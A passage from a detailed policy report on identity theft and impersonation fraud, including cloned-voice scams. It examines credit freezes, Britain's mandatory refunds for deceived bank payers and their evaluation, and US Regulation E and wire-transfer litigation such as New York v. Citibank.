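State agencies have their own procedures. Another reader who commented on the FTC's advice said a thief had drawn more than $12,615 in unemployment benefits in the reader's name. After almost a year of filing paperwork with agencies in Louisiana and Georgia, the reader turned to a US senator's office to get a response. This is one unverified account, but it is consistent with the rules, because an identity theft report creates duties mainly for credit bureaus and the companies that deal with them.

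### What a freeze does and does not stop

The centre's records, which sort 5,020 cases of misuse into five types, allow a rough estimate of how much identity theft a freeze could prevent.

| Type of misuse, year to March 2026 | Cases | Share | Would a credit freeze stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of an existing account | 2,512 | 50.0% | No |
| New account in the victim's name | 1,905 | 37.9% | Often, if the provider checks a credit file |
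| Fraudulent employment | 244 | 4.9% | No |
| Crime committed using the victim's identity | 200 | 4.0% | No |
| Tax misuse | 159 | 3.2% | No, but a tax PIN stops false returns |

Freezes prevent fewer new accounts than the centre's description suggests. Credit cards, personal loans, car loans and mortgages, where the lender nearly always checks a credit file, account for 959 of the 1,905 new-account cases, or about half, and for 19% of all misuse. The rest include current accounts, phone contracts, federal student loans, unemployment claims and leases. Banks often vet new current accounts through specialist agencies, most federal student loans involve no credit check, and the law lets landlords see a frozen file when they screen tenants. A freeze therefore protects well against about a fifth of the misuse reported to the centre, and partially against up to another fifth.

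The true benefit may be larger, because people whose freezes worked had less reason to contact the centre. Stopping a false mortgage is also worth far more than stopping one fraudulent card payment.

A credit freeze does not prevent account takeover, because the thief uses an existing account and no new lender requests the victim's credit file. Checking accounts (25%), credit cards (19%) and email (13%) were the most common targets. In 67 cases the thief had taken over the victim's account with a credit bureau, which might let the thief lift a freeze. The defences against takeover are new passwords, a second login step and a call to the bank.

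The law also lets employers see a frozen credit file, and an employer can hire someone without checking their file at all. This casts doubt on the centre's advice that freezing a child's credit is the main defence against fraudulent employment, which makes up 40% of the misuse cases the centre records for children and dependants. The freeze should stop loans in the child's name, but it is hard to see how it would stop a stranger working under the child's number. A false criminal record is held in police and court files, which no credit bureau controls.

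Nor would a freeze have helped Deborah Del Mastro, because no lender was involved and she made the payments herself.

### Evidence that alerts and freezes help

The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In *Financial Fraud Through the Lens of Extended Fraud Alerts*, Blascak, Cheney and colleagues (2025) followed 50,103 people who placed an extended alert between the start of 2008 and the third quarter of 2013. They used a random 5% sample of Equifax files, stored as quarterly snapshots that nobody revises later, so false accounts stay visible even after the victim has had them removed from the live file.

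For each quarter, the researchers compared people who had placed an alert with people who placed one only at the end of the period. The thefts were visible in the credit files. In the quarter of the alert, the average filer had 0.6 more credit applications than the usual 1.1. In the year before the alert, about one filer in seven had an extra bank card opened. Some files showed an address change that was reversed a quarter later, as one would expect if a thief had a card sent elsewhere.

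The damage to credit scores was small and brief. Scores fell by 2.5 points on average just before the alert, then rose to about 11 points above their old level and stayed there for up to five years. The share of filers with a "prime" score, which brings cheaper loans, rose by about 5 percentage points from its low point. Debts in collection became less common. Filers took out more car loans and mortgages and repaid them at least as well as before.

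Removing a thief's debts can restore a credit score, but should not raise it above where it began. Blascak and colleagues think the theft made people more attentive. Filers received free credit reports, probably found old errors unrelated to the theft, and managed their credit more carefully afterwards. Some filers may instead have disputed genuine debts, or been tidying their files before applying for a mortgage. The researchers tested the mortgage explanation by looking at filers with no recent credit applications. Their address reversals also clustered tightly around the alert, which suggests the thefts were real.

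The study shows that people who use the system tend to do well, but not that the alert was the reason, because it does not compare them with similar victims who never filed. An alert also comes with free reports, disputes and a new interest in one's own credit, and the study cannot separate their effects. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to all victims.

Self-selection is probably the most serious limitation. In the national crime surveys used to describe filers, most were white homeowners with relatively high incomes, and they tended to have more education. Blascak and colleagues suggest that such people may be better able to get through a complicated process, but also judge filers broadly similar to other victims. Poorer and Black Americans more often suffer the hardest kinds of identity theft, so the people who would gain most from an alert may be the least likely to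 place one. The sample also excludes anyone without a continuous credit file from 2006 to 2013, including many young adults. In the centre's records, new accounts make up 58% of misuse among people aged 18 to 24, the highest share of any adult age group.

Few victims use these tools. Blascak and colleagues cite survey figures showing that only about 8% of identity-theft victims contacted a credit bureau. About a third of victims of the more severe types did so, and about a third of those gave the bureau a police report, or roughly one in nine victims of the more severe types. The 50,103 filers represent about a million people nationally over almost six years, a small fraction of the country's victims.

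There is less evidence on freezes. In *Consumer Use of Fraud Alerts and Credit Freezes*, Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2014) analysed the use of both tools, but freezes only became free nationally in September 2018, so their figures would be a poor guide to how many people have one now. They also noted that these protections can impose costs on lenders, credit bureaus and sometimes consumers. The centre calls a freeze the strongest preventive measure, but it does not compare people who had one with people who did not. The argument for freezes rests on how they work, and it is a good one for loans that depend on a credit file. A study of new-account fraud before and after freezes became free would give a better idea of how much they help.

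### Why a voice or a face fits badly

The US system does best where one report obliges many institutions to act and where someone can lock or replace what the thief stole. A call to one credit bureau places an alert that every lender checking the file will see. A bank can cancel a card number, and the IRS can issue a new PIN. Victims must do the work themselves where they have to persuade each company or agency separately, as with business records and state benefits.

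People cannot replace their voice or face, so criminals can still use every recording of the voice of Del Mastro's daughter Sarah. Deleting recordings from social media may make copying harder, but it does nothing about copies that criminals already have.

A Social Security number is very hard to change, since the government issues replacements only in limited circumstances. A credit freeze makes a stolen number much less useful when a lender checks it, so a thief may keep the number for years and still fail to get a loan. No similar check protects a person who is impersonated. When Deborah Del Mastro received a call in a fake version of her daughter's voice, no institution screened it, and there was no register that could have alerted her phone to a clone reported by her daughter.

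The existing model could work where a voice or face has to pass through a checkpoint. A customer whose bank recognises her by voice can ask it to use a password instead, which replaces the credential even though her voice stays the same. Platforms could play a similar role for fake advertisements, such as those showing the surgeon David Amron, by blocking further copies after one complaint. An identity theft report does not currently oblige them to do so.

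The right to business records might help Amron a little. It belongs to anyone whose "means of identification" a criminal has used, and federal criminal law defines that phrase to include voice prints and other unique biometric data. He could argue that a platform that sold advertising to the people using his face must give him their application and payment records. The argument is speculative, since a synthetic likeness may not count as biometric data, and the platform could withhold anything resembling browsing records. Even if he won, he would learn who had paid for the advertisement but would not get the fake removed.

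A code word is the closest thing a family has to a replaceable credential. Relatives can change it whenever they think a stranger has learned it. But it protects them only if the person who answers the phone remembers to ask for it, and a frightened parent may not.

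## Britain's mandatory refunds for deceived payers

Credit freezes and corrected records barely help people who are tricked into sending money. Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund most customers whom a criminal deceives into sending a domestic bank transfer. Seers, reporting for Reuters, describes the UK as the only country with such a requirement.

The rule replaced a voluntary code that many major banks had followed since 2019. In 2023 the firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to APP fraud, while other firms refunded 17%. Receiving banks, whose accounts the criminals used, generally paid nothing. Parliament then told the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees the UK's payment systems, to make refunds compulsory. The PSR's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) set most of the terms. The main evidence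 on how the rule has worked is *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (July 2026), which the PSR commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics.

### Which payments count

The rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff. It covers only payments between UK accounts made through Faster Payments, which carries near-instant bank transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. A criminal must have deceived the customer about who would receive the money or what it was for, and the money must have gone to an account the customer does not control.

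The refund rule does not cover cash, card payments, transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, payments for unlawful purposes, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts. It also excludes transfers between two customers of the same bank, because the bank moves the money internally, and "civil disputes", such as a complaint that a genuine trader did bad work.

Three victims of AI impersonation would have had no right to a refund under this rule, even if the frauds had happened in Britain. Del Mastro wired money for cash collection in Mexico, Sharon Brightwell handed banknotes to a driver, and Arup was far too large a company to qualify. A mother in Leeds who hears a clone of her son's voice and uses her banking app to pay a UK mule account would have a right to a refund. She is no more deceived than Del Mastro was, but the criminal collected the money in a way the rule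 covers.

### From report to refund

A claim goes through five steps:

1. The customer reports the scam to the sending bank as soon as she realises what has happened, and within 13 months of the last payment.
2. The sending bank notifies the receiving bank within two hours.
3. The sending bank decides whether the claim qualifies. It normally has five business days, but it can pause the clock while it gathers information. It must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day after the report.
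4. If the claim qualifies, the sending bank refunds the customer up to £85,000. It may keep back an excess of up to £100.
5. The receiving bank pays half the cost of the refund.

The sending bank can refuse to refund a customer who has failed to meet the "consumer standard of caution", but only if the failure amounts to gross negligence, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. The standard requires customers to consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam, report promptly, answer reasonable questions about the claim and, if asked, inform the police or let the bank do so. Only the duty to consider warnings concerns the decision to pay. A convincing fake voice should make gross negligence harder to establish, since a frightened parent has an understandable reason to ignore a warning.

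Neither this standard nor the excess applies to vulnerable customers if their vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. A customer counts as vulnerable if their personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm.

If a victim sends a fraudster £6,000 and her bank deducts the full £100 excess, she gets back £5,900. The sending and receiving banks each pay £2,950 if the excess is deducted before they split the cost. If her bank treats her as vulnerable or waives the excess, she gets back £6,000 and each bank pays £3,000. A customer who lost £80 to a fake online shop could get nothing, because the excess is larger than the loss.

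Victims who lose more than the £85,000 cap are not guaranteed a full refund. Suppose a criminal poses as a solicitor and a house buyer sends him £150,000 by CHAPS. If the buyer's bank doesn't deduct an excess, it must refund £85,000, of which the bank that received the payment covers half, or £42,500. The buyer loses the other £65,000 unless their bank chooses to pay more than the rule requires.

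Banks fund most of these refunds, because sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of qualifying claims from the accounts that received the money.

### The fight over the cap

The PSR first planned a cap of £415,000, which would have covered the house buyer in full. City AM's *Regulator confirms U-turn on maximum amount banks must refund fraud victims* attributes the late cut to heavy industry lobbying and pressure from ministers. Critics of the higher cap feared smaller firms could not afford it. The Payments Association, an industry body, had asked for a limit of £30,000, according to FF News' *The Payments Association Calls on the Newly Appointed Economic Secretary*. The consumer group Which? objected that a lower cap would expose victims of high-value fraud to life-changing harm.

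The PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams* (2024) proposed a refund cap of £85,000 because that matched the deposit guarantee, the sum that savers can recover if a bank fails. The guarantee rose to £120,000 in December 2025, but the refund cap did not. If the two still matched, a house buyer who lost £120,000 or more would get another £35,000.

In the rule's first year, 108 qualifying claims, or 0.07% of the total, exceeded the cap. These victims lost £8.2 million above the limit, of which firms voluntarily refunded £2.9 million. That left £5.3 million unrefunded, an average of about £49,000 per victim. The higher cap would have returned £4.9 million of this, much less than the £30 million a year that the PSR had expected the cut to remove from protection. So far the cap has affected few victims, but more such claims may come because large investment scams often take a long time to surface.

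### Three refund rates

Figures for the share of money or claims refunded differ widely. Frontier reports 65%, up from 54% before the rule. The regulator's dashboard, PSR (2026), shows 88%. When Frontier's review came out, the PSR announced that firms were refunding 97%.

| Rate | What firms refunded | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, Frontier Economics | Refunds paid from January to September 2025 | All confirmed APP losses that customers claimed for, including many that the rule excludes |
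| 88%, PSR | £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026 | The value of claims that firms accepted, at least in part |
| 97%, PSR | Not specified as money or as a number of claims | "Claims in-scope of the policy", with no calculation given |

The 65% and 88% figures are compatible. Suppose customers claim for losses of £1 million. Their banks decide that £250,000 of this falls outside the rule, perhaps because the money went to crypto exchanges. After applying the excess and the cap, they refund £660,000 of the other £750,000. The regulator's method divides the refunds by £750,000, giving a rate of 88%, while Frontier's divides them by the full £1 million, giving 66%.

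The 88% figure is a flawed measure of fairness because it leaves out claims that banks wrongly refuse, so those refusals do not lower it. Frontier's 65% has the opposite problem, because it counts money that no firm had a duty to refund. But it is the better guide to what a typical claimant can expect, and is close to the 64% that Frontier derives from figures published by UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The 97% is best left aside until the PSR explains it, because the regulator's first-anniversary announcement, PSR (2025), gave the same number as the share of claims that firms had resolved within 35 days.

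All three rates also exclude victims who never claim a refund. In a survey of 1,448 adults that the PSR released with that announcement, 49% of APP fraud victims had not tried to get a refund, and 71% of respondents did not know about the policy. The share of stolen money that victims recover must therefore be below 65%. The size of the gap is hard to estimate because people who do not claim have probably lost smaller sums.

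### Speed, refusals and the luck of the bank

In the 18 months to March 2026, customers made about 438,300 claims, and firms judged 301,500 of them to qualify. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35. This is much faster than most victims of serious identity theft can expect, but closed claims include refusals, and large claims take longer. In the first year, the claims closed within five business days made up only 60% of the total value claimed.

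Firms refused only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. But five firms in Frontier's data rejected 20% of claims by value as civil disputes, while others rejected 2% or less on that ground. Some of the gap may come from how firms record claims, since a call centre can turn away an obvious dispute before anyone logs it. The line between fraud and a civil dispute could still matter for fake endorsements. If a patient paid by bank transfer for a cream recommended by a fabricated David Amron, and a product arrived, a bank might call it a dispute about the quality of goods.

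Individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of the money their customers had lost. The range was 48% to 94% among firms that had signed the old voluntary code and 21% to 45% among the others. These rates are not a reliable ranking of firms' honesty, because a firm whose customers often buy cryptocurrency will have a low rate even if it pays every refund it owes, and several firms have struggled to report their data correctly.

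Firms seem to apply the same rules differently. One refused 28% of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, while most large firms refused under 1% on that ground. Firms identified the customer as vulnerable in between 2% and 38% of claims. Firms outside the old code took an excess in 93% of claims, compared with 53% for former signatories. A consumer group told Frontier of two cases with the same facts in which "Bank A refunded within five days, and Bank B has flatly refused".

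Claiming a refund can itself distress victims. One of Frontier's interviewees described a victim who felt that "the bank treated her worse than the criminal did", partly because it demanded so much information. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 on clearer guidance about caution, civil disputes and transfers between a customer's own accounts. The consultation will also cover claims that firms cannot resolve in 35 business days. The regulator expects to publish its decision in May 2027.

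### Did the rule reduce fraud?

The PSR wanted mandatory refunds to give banks a reason to stop fraudulent payments, as well as to return money to victims. The rule took effect at every firm on the same day, so Frontier had no control group to test this. It instead used contribution analysis, setting out the chain of effects that the rule ought to produce and looking for evidence of each link. It collected monthly data from 23 firms that together handle 95% of Faster Payments, received 15 survey responses and held 25 interviews.

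Frontier mainly compared April to December 2023, before the PSR had finalised the rule, with the year from October 2024. It left out the months in between, when firms were preparing. It dated each scam by when the payment happened and, to make the periods comparable, counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Losses peak every summer, so it also adjusted for the season.

On this basis, monthly losses were 21% lower after the rule took effect, equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in spring and summer 2025. Losses per £1 million sent through Faster Payments fell from £181 to £116, so a drop in the total amount sent cannot explain the improvement.

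Frontier's best evidence that the rule contributed is that the firms with the most to lose from it improved the most. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all. One firm outside the old code said the new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" that followed.

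This is persuasive but not conclusive. A firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and weak firms had the most room to catch up. Around the same time, Britain also extended its service for checking a recipient's name to more firms, in October 2023 and October 2024, and on 30 October 2024 the government gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments. Frontier's conclusion that the rule drove the fall "at least partially" seems right, but the evidence does not support crediting the rule with the whole £73 million, as the PSR's announcement did.

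The banks dispute that fraud fell. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) accepts that refunds have improved outcomes for victims but argues that they are not stopping fraud. Its count of APP losses rose by 19% in 2025. UK Finance objected that data organised by payment date give an incomplete picture. It counts losses when a bank closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes scams that began before the rule, as well as losses by business customers and on payments abroad. Frontier found that the two sets of data broadly agree once it counts claims by date and leaves out investment scams.

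That reconciles the figures for 2025, but more recent ones are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. Payments outside the rule may account for some of the rise, but refunds under the rule also reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since it began. Some of these claims may come from slow scams that started after October 2024 and were only recently discovered. If so, the first-year fall was smaller than it looked.

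### Two different sums of £73 million

Frontier's review contains two figures of £73 million a year, and they measure different things. One is the fall in fraud losses. The other is the gain to consumers, which it reaches by adding two amounts:

| Amount a year | What it measures |
|---|---|
| £34 million | The part of the fall in fraud that victims would have had to bear, at the old refund rate of 54% |
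| £39 million | Extra refunds from raising the rate from 54% to 65%, if fraud had stayed at its 2023 level |
| £73 million | Total gain to consumers |

The extra refunds are a transfer from payment firms to victims, so they are not a saving for the country as a whole. Frontier therefore judged the rule by comparing the £73 million fall in fraud with what firms spent on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. It estimated that spending at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The total firms paid in refunds did not change, because lower fraud offset the higher refund rate.

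The cost estimate is less reliable because it scales up answers from 17 firms, which found it hard to separate spending caused by the rule from spending they would have made anyway. The burden was uneven, and one firm's annual refund bill rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of its revenue.

### Testing the objections

Critics worried that guaranteed refunds would make people careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. The low rate of refusals for carelessness, though often cited in reply, is weak evidence against this, since one bank told regulators that it had never used this ground because the threshold was "extremely high". Better evidence is that only 24% of consumers in a survey cited by Frontier knew about the policy, and people are unlikely to take more risks because of a protection they have never heard of. This may change as the policy becomes better known. The rise in scam payments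 in 2025 was mostly in low-value purchase scams, where one might expect carelessness to show first, although Frontier also found signs that criminals were splitting losses into several smaller payments.

A customer could also invent a scam to claim a refund, perhaps with a friend who holds the receiving account. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value, and 0.2% by number, because they concluded that the customer was committing fraud. The true figure is probably higher, since these are only the cases where firms had enough evidence to refuse, and a few firms suspect that such claims have increased but cannot prove it. Nothing suggests that the figure is high enough to undermine the scheme.

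There is less evidence on how added checks and delays affect honest payers. Firms have introduced them mainly for payments to crypto exchanges, payments abroad, and customers they consider vulnerable or suspect of running mule accounts. Use of Faster Payments has kept growing, but that does not show how delays affected people making legitimate payments. The PSR had forecast that delays would cost £6 million to £25 million a year, and Frontier did not estimate the actual cost. The Payments Association had predicted that small firms would leave the market and that vulnerable customers would lose their accounts. Frontier found no clear evidence of more firms leaving, but it warns that such effects could take longer than a year to appear.

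The most serious objection is that criminals can tell victims to send money by routes the rule does not cover. Losses from international APP scams were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but they were already growing before the PSR finalised the rule, and Frontier's measure of APP losses includes many of them. Which? (2026) also points to sharp rises in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank.

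The £39 million rise in international losses could turn the rule's net benefit into a loss. If the rule caused the whole rise, and slow scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as other scams, Frontier's estimate of the net benefit ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Without that assumption about slow scams, the break-even point is somewhere between 44% and 74% of the rise. The rule is a net loss if it caused more than that, but the true share is unknown. Frontier still thinks the overall benefit is probably positive because fraud would have grown without the rule, but it could not measure that growth.

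Displacement also shifts the harm onto victims whom criminals steer from UK transfers to foreign ones, because they lose the right to a refund as well as the money. If the refund rule caused the whole international increase, the gain to consumers would fall from £73 million a year to £34 million.

### Slow scams and AI

Comparing losses reported within six months misses about a fifth of the value that victims eventually report, and the gap is largest for investment scams. A claims company that gave Frontier data on 594 investment cases found that victims took as long as 18 months, on average, to report. The evaluation therefore cannot show whether the rule reduced these scams. Frontier argues that banks have at least as much incentive to stop investment scams as other scams, because the losses are usually larger. That is reasonable for losses up to the cap, but a customer who believes in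 an investment may be harder to dissuade than one buying a sofa from a stranger.

Some of these victims could also miss the 13-month limit for claims, which runs from the last payment. Someone who pays a lump sum and waits two years for the returns will be too late, though someone who keeps paying for a year may still be in time. The PSR has said it will consider this limit in its review.

The evaluation does not estimate any effect specific to AI. Firms classify scams by type and payment route, not by whether the criminal used a cloned voice or a fabricated video. Frontier suggests that AI would have increased losses without the rule, in which case the true benefit is greater than the measured fall. This is plausible, but the review has no figures to support it. Which? goes further and treats the rise in transfers outside the scheme as a sign of AI-driven scams, though those totals don't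 record AI use either.

The available breakdown does not suggest a surge in cloned-voice calls that end in UK bank transfers. Payment Expert (2026) reports that a category that includes invoice, chief-executive and other impersonation fraud fell in 2025 to its lowest level in several years, and made up less than a quarter of APP losses, down from more than half in 2020. Credit Connect's *£629.3m stolen by fraudsters in 2025* (2025) reports that impersonation cases fell by 16% and losses by 14% in the first half of 2025.

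These figures could still include many scams that used synthetic media without identifying them. A fake video of a celebrity recommending a trading platform would normally count as investment fraud, which accounted for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. If Britain follows the same pattern, the evaluation is weakest on the type of scam where AI causes the largest losses.

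## Refund claims under US payment law

The United States has no general equivalent of Britain's refund rule for people who are tricked into sending money themselves. It does have an older and in some ways stronger rule for money that somebody else takes from a consumer's account. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which the CFPB applies through Regulation E, a customer with a valid claim who reports promptly usually loses no more than $50. Customers whose losses fall outside these rules can lose the full amount. Coverage may depend on whether the customer read out a code that let a scammer make the transfer or pressed "send" herself.

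### What counts as unauthorised

A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* apply this definition to debit cards, cash machines and person-to-person payment apps. The account must be for personal or household use, so a company such as Arup would have no claim.

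The main exception concerns access that the customer "furnished". If a woman lends her nephew her debit card to buy groceries and he also withdraws $400 for himself, she bears the whole loss, unless she had already told her bank that he no longer had permission. But the official commentary on Regulation E, in CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or code through fraud or robbery. Without this rule, banks could try to use the exception against almost any phishing victim, since she did in a sense hand over her password. The FAQs apply the rule to a caller who poses as the customer's bank and talks her into revealing a texted confirmation code, which in the CFPB's view does not count as furnishing access.

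The CFPB could withdraw the FAQs more easily than a regulation because they are guidance, but courts have also taken this approach. National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* cites *Green v. Capital One*, in which a New York federal court applied the fraud rule even though the customer had given access voluntarily.

### How much the customer can lose

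A customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly she reports it. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her card or code, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, the limit is $500. If she doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can lose everything the thief takes between the end of those 60 days and her report.

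The higher limits apply only to losses that the bank proves a prompt report would have prevented. In *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, Benton (2025) gives two examples in which a customer learns on Monday that her card has been stolen but waits until Friday to report it. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she can lose $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she can lose only $150, because a report by Wednesday would have prevented only the $100 theft.

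Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if the customer wrote her PIN on the card. European law is stricter with careless customers but requires banks to refund them sooner. In October 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) required a Polish bank to refund a phished customer immediately. The bank could then try to reclaim the money by proving gross negligence.

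These rules also protect a customer when a criminal uses a clone of his voice to pass his bank's telephone checks. If the criminal used no card, code or other "means of access", the customer owes nothing for transfers up to 60 days after the statement. It is unclear whether a copied voice counts as a stolen means of access, but a customer who reports within two days would owe at most $50 even if it does.

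### The duty to investigate

The customer can report an error by phone, though the bank may ask her to confirm it in writing within ten business days. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, sets out what must follow:

1. The bank starts investigating promptly. It cannot wait for a police report or make the customer contact the merchant first.
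2. It reaches a decision within ten business days, or takes up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits her account in the meantime. It may hold back up to $50 of the credit if it has reason to believe the transfer was unauthorised.
3. If it finds an error, it corrects it within one business day.
4. If it finds no error, it explains why in writing and tells her that she can ask for the documents it relied on. It can then take back the provisional credit.

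The limit is 90 days for foreign transactions, debit card purchases and new accounts. The customer has full use of the provisional credit during the investigation.

The bank also has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer. If it cannot, it must treat the transfer as unauthorised. A record showing that someone entered the right code is not enough to prove authorisation, because a thief may have tricked the customer into revealing the code.

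These duties do not guarantee that a claim will succeed. In 2024 a federal court in California dismissed a class action by three customers who alleged that Bank of America had failed to investigate their Zelle claims properly, according to Riker Danzig's *Bank of America and Zelle Establish Compliance with the EFTA* (2024).

### One cloned voice, three outcomes

Suppose a criminal clones a young man's voice and calls his mother, who has $4,000 in her checking account.

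In one version, the caller says he is locked out of an account and needs the code that just arrived on her phone. She reads it out, and he uses it to log in to her bank and send himself $4,000. The transfer is unauthorised because the caller made it with a code he got by fraud. If she reports it within two business days, she should get back at least $3,950.

Her bank might object that she meant to give the code to her son, and the CFPB's example involves a caller posing as a bank, not a relative. The objection still looks weak because her son never received the code. By contrast, if she had let her real son log in to move $400 and he had taken $4,000, she would have no claim, because he would only have exceeded the authority she gave him.

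In another version, the caller offers to fix a problem with her account and asks her to install software that lets him control her computer. If he then sends the $4,000 himself, the result is the same as with the code. But if he leaves her to send it, she could lose the whole sum.

*Vitalis v. cPort Credit Union* (2026) is a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. According to her complaint, Brenda Vitalis let a man posing as a PayPal representative control her computer, and he set up online access to her accounts. Without her knowledge, he borrowed $30,000 against her home equity and moved it into her checking account. He then told her he had sent her $30,000 instead of a $300 refund, and she withdrew the money in cash and deposited it in a machine he chose. He repeated the trick a couple of days later, and her losses came to $58,000.

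The credit union argued that she had "benefited" from the transfers because the money went into her own accounts. The judge rejected this and found that she had properly alleged unauthorised transfers. But he ruled that she could not recover the $58,000 under the Act, because the loss came from withdrawals and deposits she had made herself. Her only remaining claim under the Act concerned the credit union's handling of her complaint. The usual award for such a claim is between $100 and $1,000, though a court can sometimes triple it.

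The ruling follows the wording of the Act, but the result is hard to defend as policy. If the man had sent the borrowed money straight to his own account, Vitalis would have had a strong claim to nearly all of it. Criminals can therefore defeat a refund claim by getting the victim to carry out the last step in moving the money.

In the simplest version, a mother hears a fake of her son's voice begging for $4,000 and sends the money. Because she started the transfer, it does not count as unauthorised, however convincing the fake was. The Maine judge quoted a 2025 California decision, *Chen v. Bank of America*, which reached the same conclusion about customers whom a fraudster induces to pay.

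| What the mother does | Who sends the money | Her claim if it goes by Zelle | Her claim if it goes by online wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads out a code | The caller | Refund of at least $3,950 if she reports within two business days | Courts disagree |
| Installs remote access, and the caller makes the payment | The caller | The same | Courts disagree |
| Sends the money herself | The mother | None under the Act, though Zelle's own rules may help | None under the Act |

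The commentary does treat a cash-machine withdrawal as unauthorised if a robber forces the customer to make it. Deborah Del Mastro, who believed that a cartel was holding her daughter, was arguably under as much pressure as a robbery victim. But this exception covers only cash machines, and she sent her money from shop counters. A parent who withdrew a ransom from a machine would have a better argument, though a court might not accept a threat made by telephone as force.

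### Wire transfers

Wires move money between banks quickly and are hard to reverse. They have traditionally come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law adopted by the states. Under Article 4A, a customer can bear the loss from a wire she never authorised if her bank had a commercially reasonable security procedure and followed it in good faith. If the caller used the mother's code to wire the $4,000, her refund could depend on whether texting a code was a reasonable safeguard. Under the Act, she would not have to show that the bank's security was at fault.

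The Act excludes transfers that banks make for consumers over interbank wire services, and Regulation E excludes "wire or other similar transfers". New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is trying to narrow that exclusion through a lawsuit she filed against Citibank in January 2024. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files coalition amicus brief* (2025), she alleges that the bank's online security was too weak and that it unlawfully refused to reimburse customers for wire fraud.

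James argues that an online wire consists of more than one transfer. Citibank first debits the customer's account, as instructed through its website, and then sends money to another bank. Only the second transfer uses an interbank wire service, so only that one falls within the exclusion. The debit is an ordinary electronic transfer, and it is unauthorised if a thief ordered it.

In January 2025, federal judge J. Paul Oetken accepted this argument in *People of the State of New York v. Citibank, N.A.* and let the main claim proceed, though he dismissed some others. Claims Journal (2025) reports his view that Congress meant to protect consumers from frauds involving technology they may not understand, because banks were better placed to bear the risk.

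Citibank replies that a wire is a single transfer from start to finish, and that the exclusion covers all of it. A strong practical argument supports this reading. A payment between two banks does not itself take money from a consumer's account, so an exclusion limited to that payment would exclude very little. New York's best answer is that the Act describes transfers made by banks and does not mention the customer's instruction. Regulation E's broader wording helps Citibank.

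Trade groups for banks and credit unions back Citibank in a joint brief. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) warns that changing how banks handle wires could take substantial time and money. Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) describes a conflict between Regulation E, which gives consumers time to dispute a payment and perhaps reverse it, and Article 4A, which is meant to make wires fast and final.

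New York also lost federal support in March 2025, when the CFPB withdrew a statement it had filed backing James. Manatt's *Federal Courts Split on Whether the Electronic Funds Transfer Act Applies* infers that the bureau's new leaders agree with the banks, but the withdrawal motion, CFPB (2025), states that the bureau takes no position.

Most courts that have considered the question side with the banks. Katten lists several such rulings, including one by the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states in the same month as Oetken's, and one by Oetken's own court in a 2009 case against Citibank. In *Jung v. Discover Bank*, a fraudster posing as a bank representative persuaded a customer's spouse to complete identity checks, which enabled a $110,000 wire from the couple's account. A federal court in California ruled that the Act does not cover consumer wires and permanently dismissed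 the claim under it. A couple in the same position in New York could, for now, rely on Oetken's reasoning.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed in September 2025 to hear Citibank's appeal early. *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (Perera, 2026) reports that the judges "seemed responsive" to the bank's arguments at the hearing on 6 April 2026. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, but most earlier rulings also favor Citibank, so it looks more likely to win. Cozen O'Connor expected a decision later in 2026, but none appears to have come by early December. Any decision will not bind courts in other parts of the country.

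The decision will also affect a clause in Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* that makes customers responsible for transfer requests in their name "whether or not authorized", as far as the law permits. The Act bars customers from signing away their rights, so if it covers online wires, the bank could not use this clause to refuse a refund that the Act requires.

A win for New York could bring refunds to people who lose control of their accounts, but not to those whom a cloned voice persuades to pay. The case concerns payments ordered by thieves, and Oetken's ruling is about whether the Act covers the resulting debit. A mother deceived into ordering a wire herself would still have authorised it.

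### Zelle and its own refund rules

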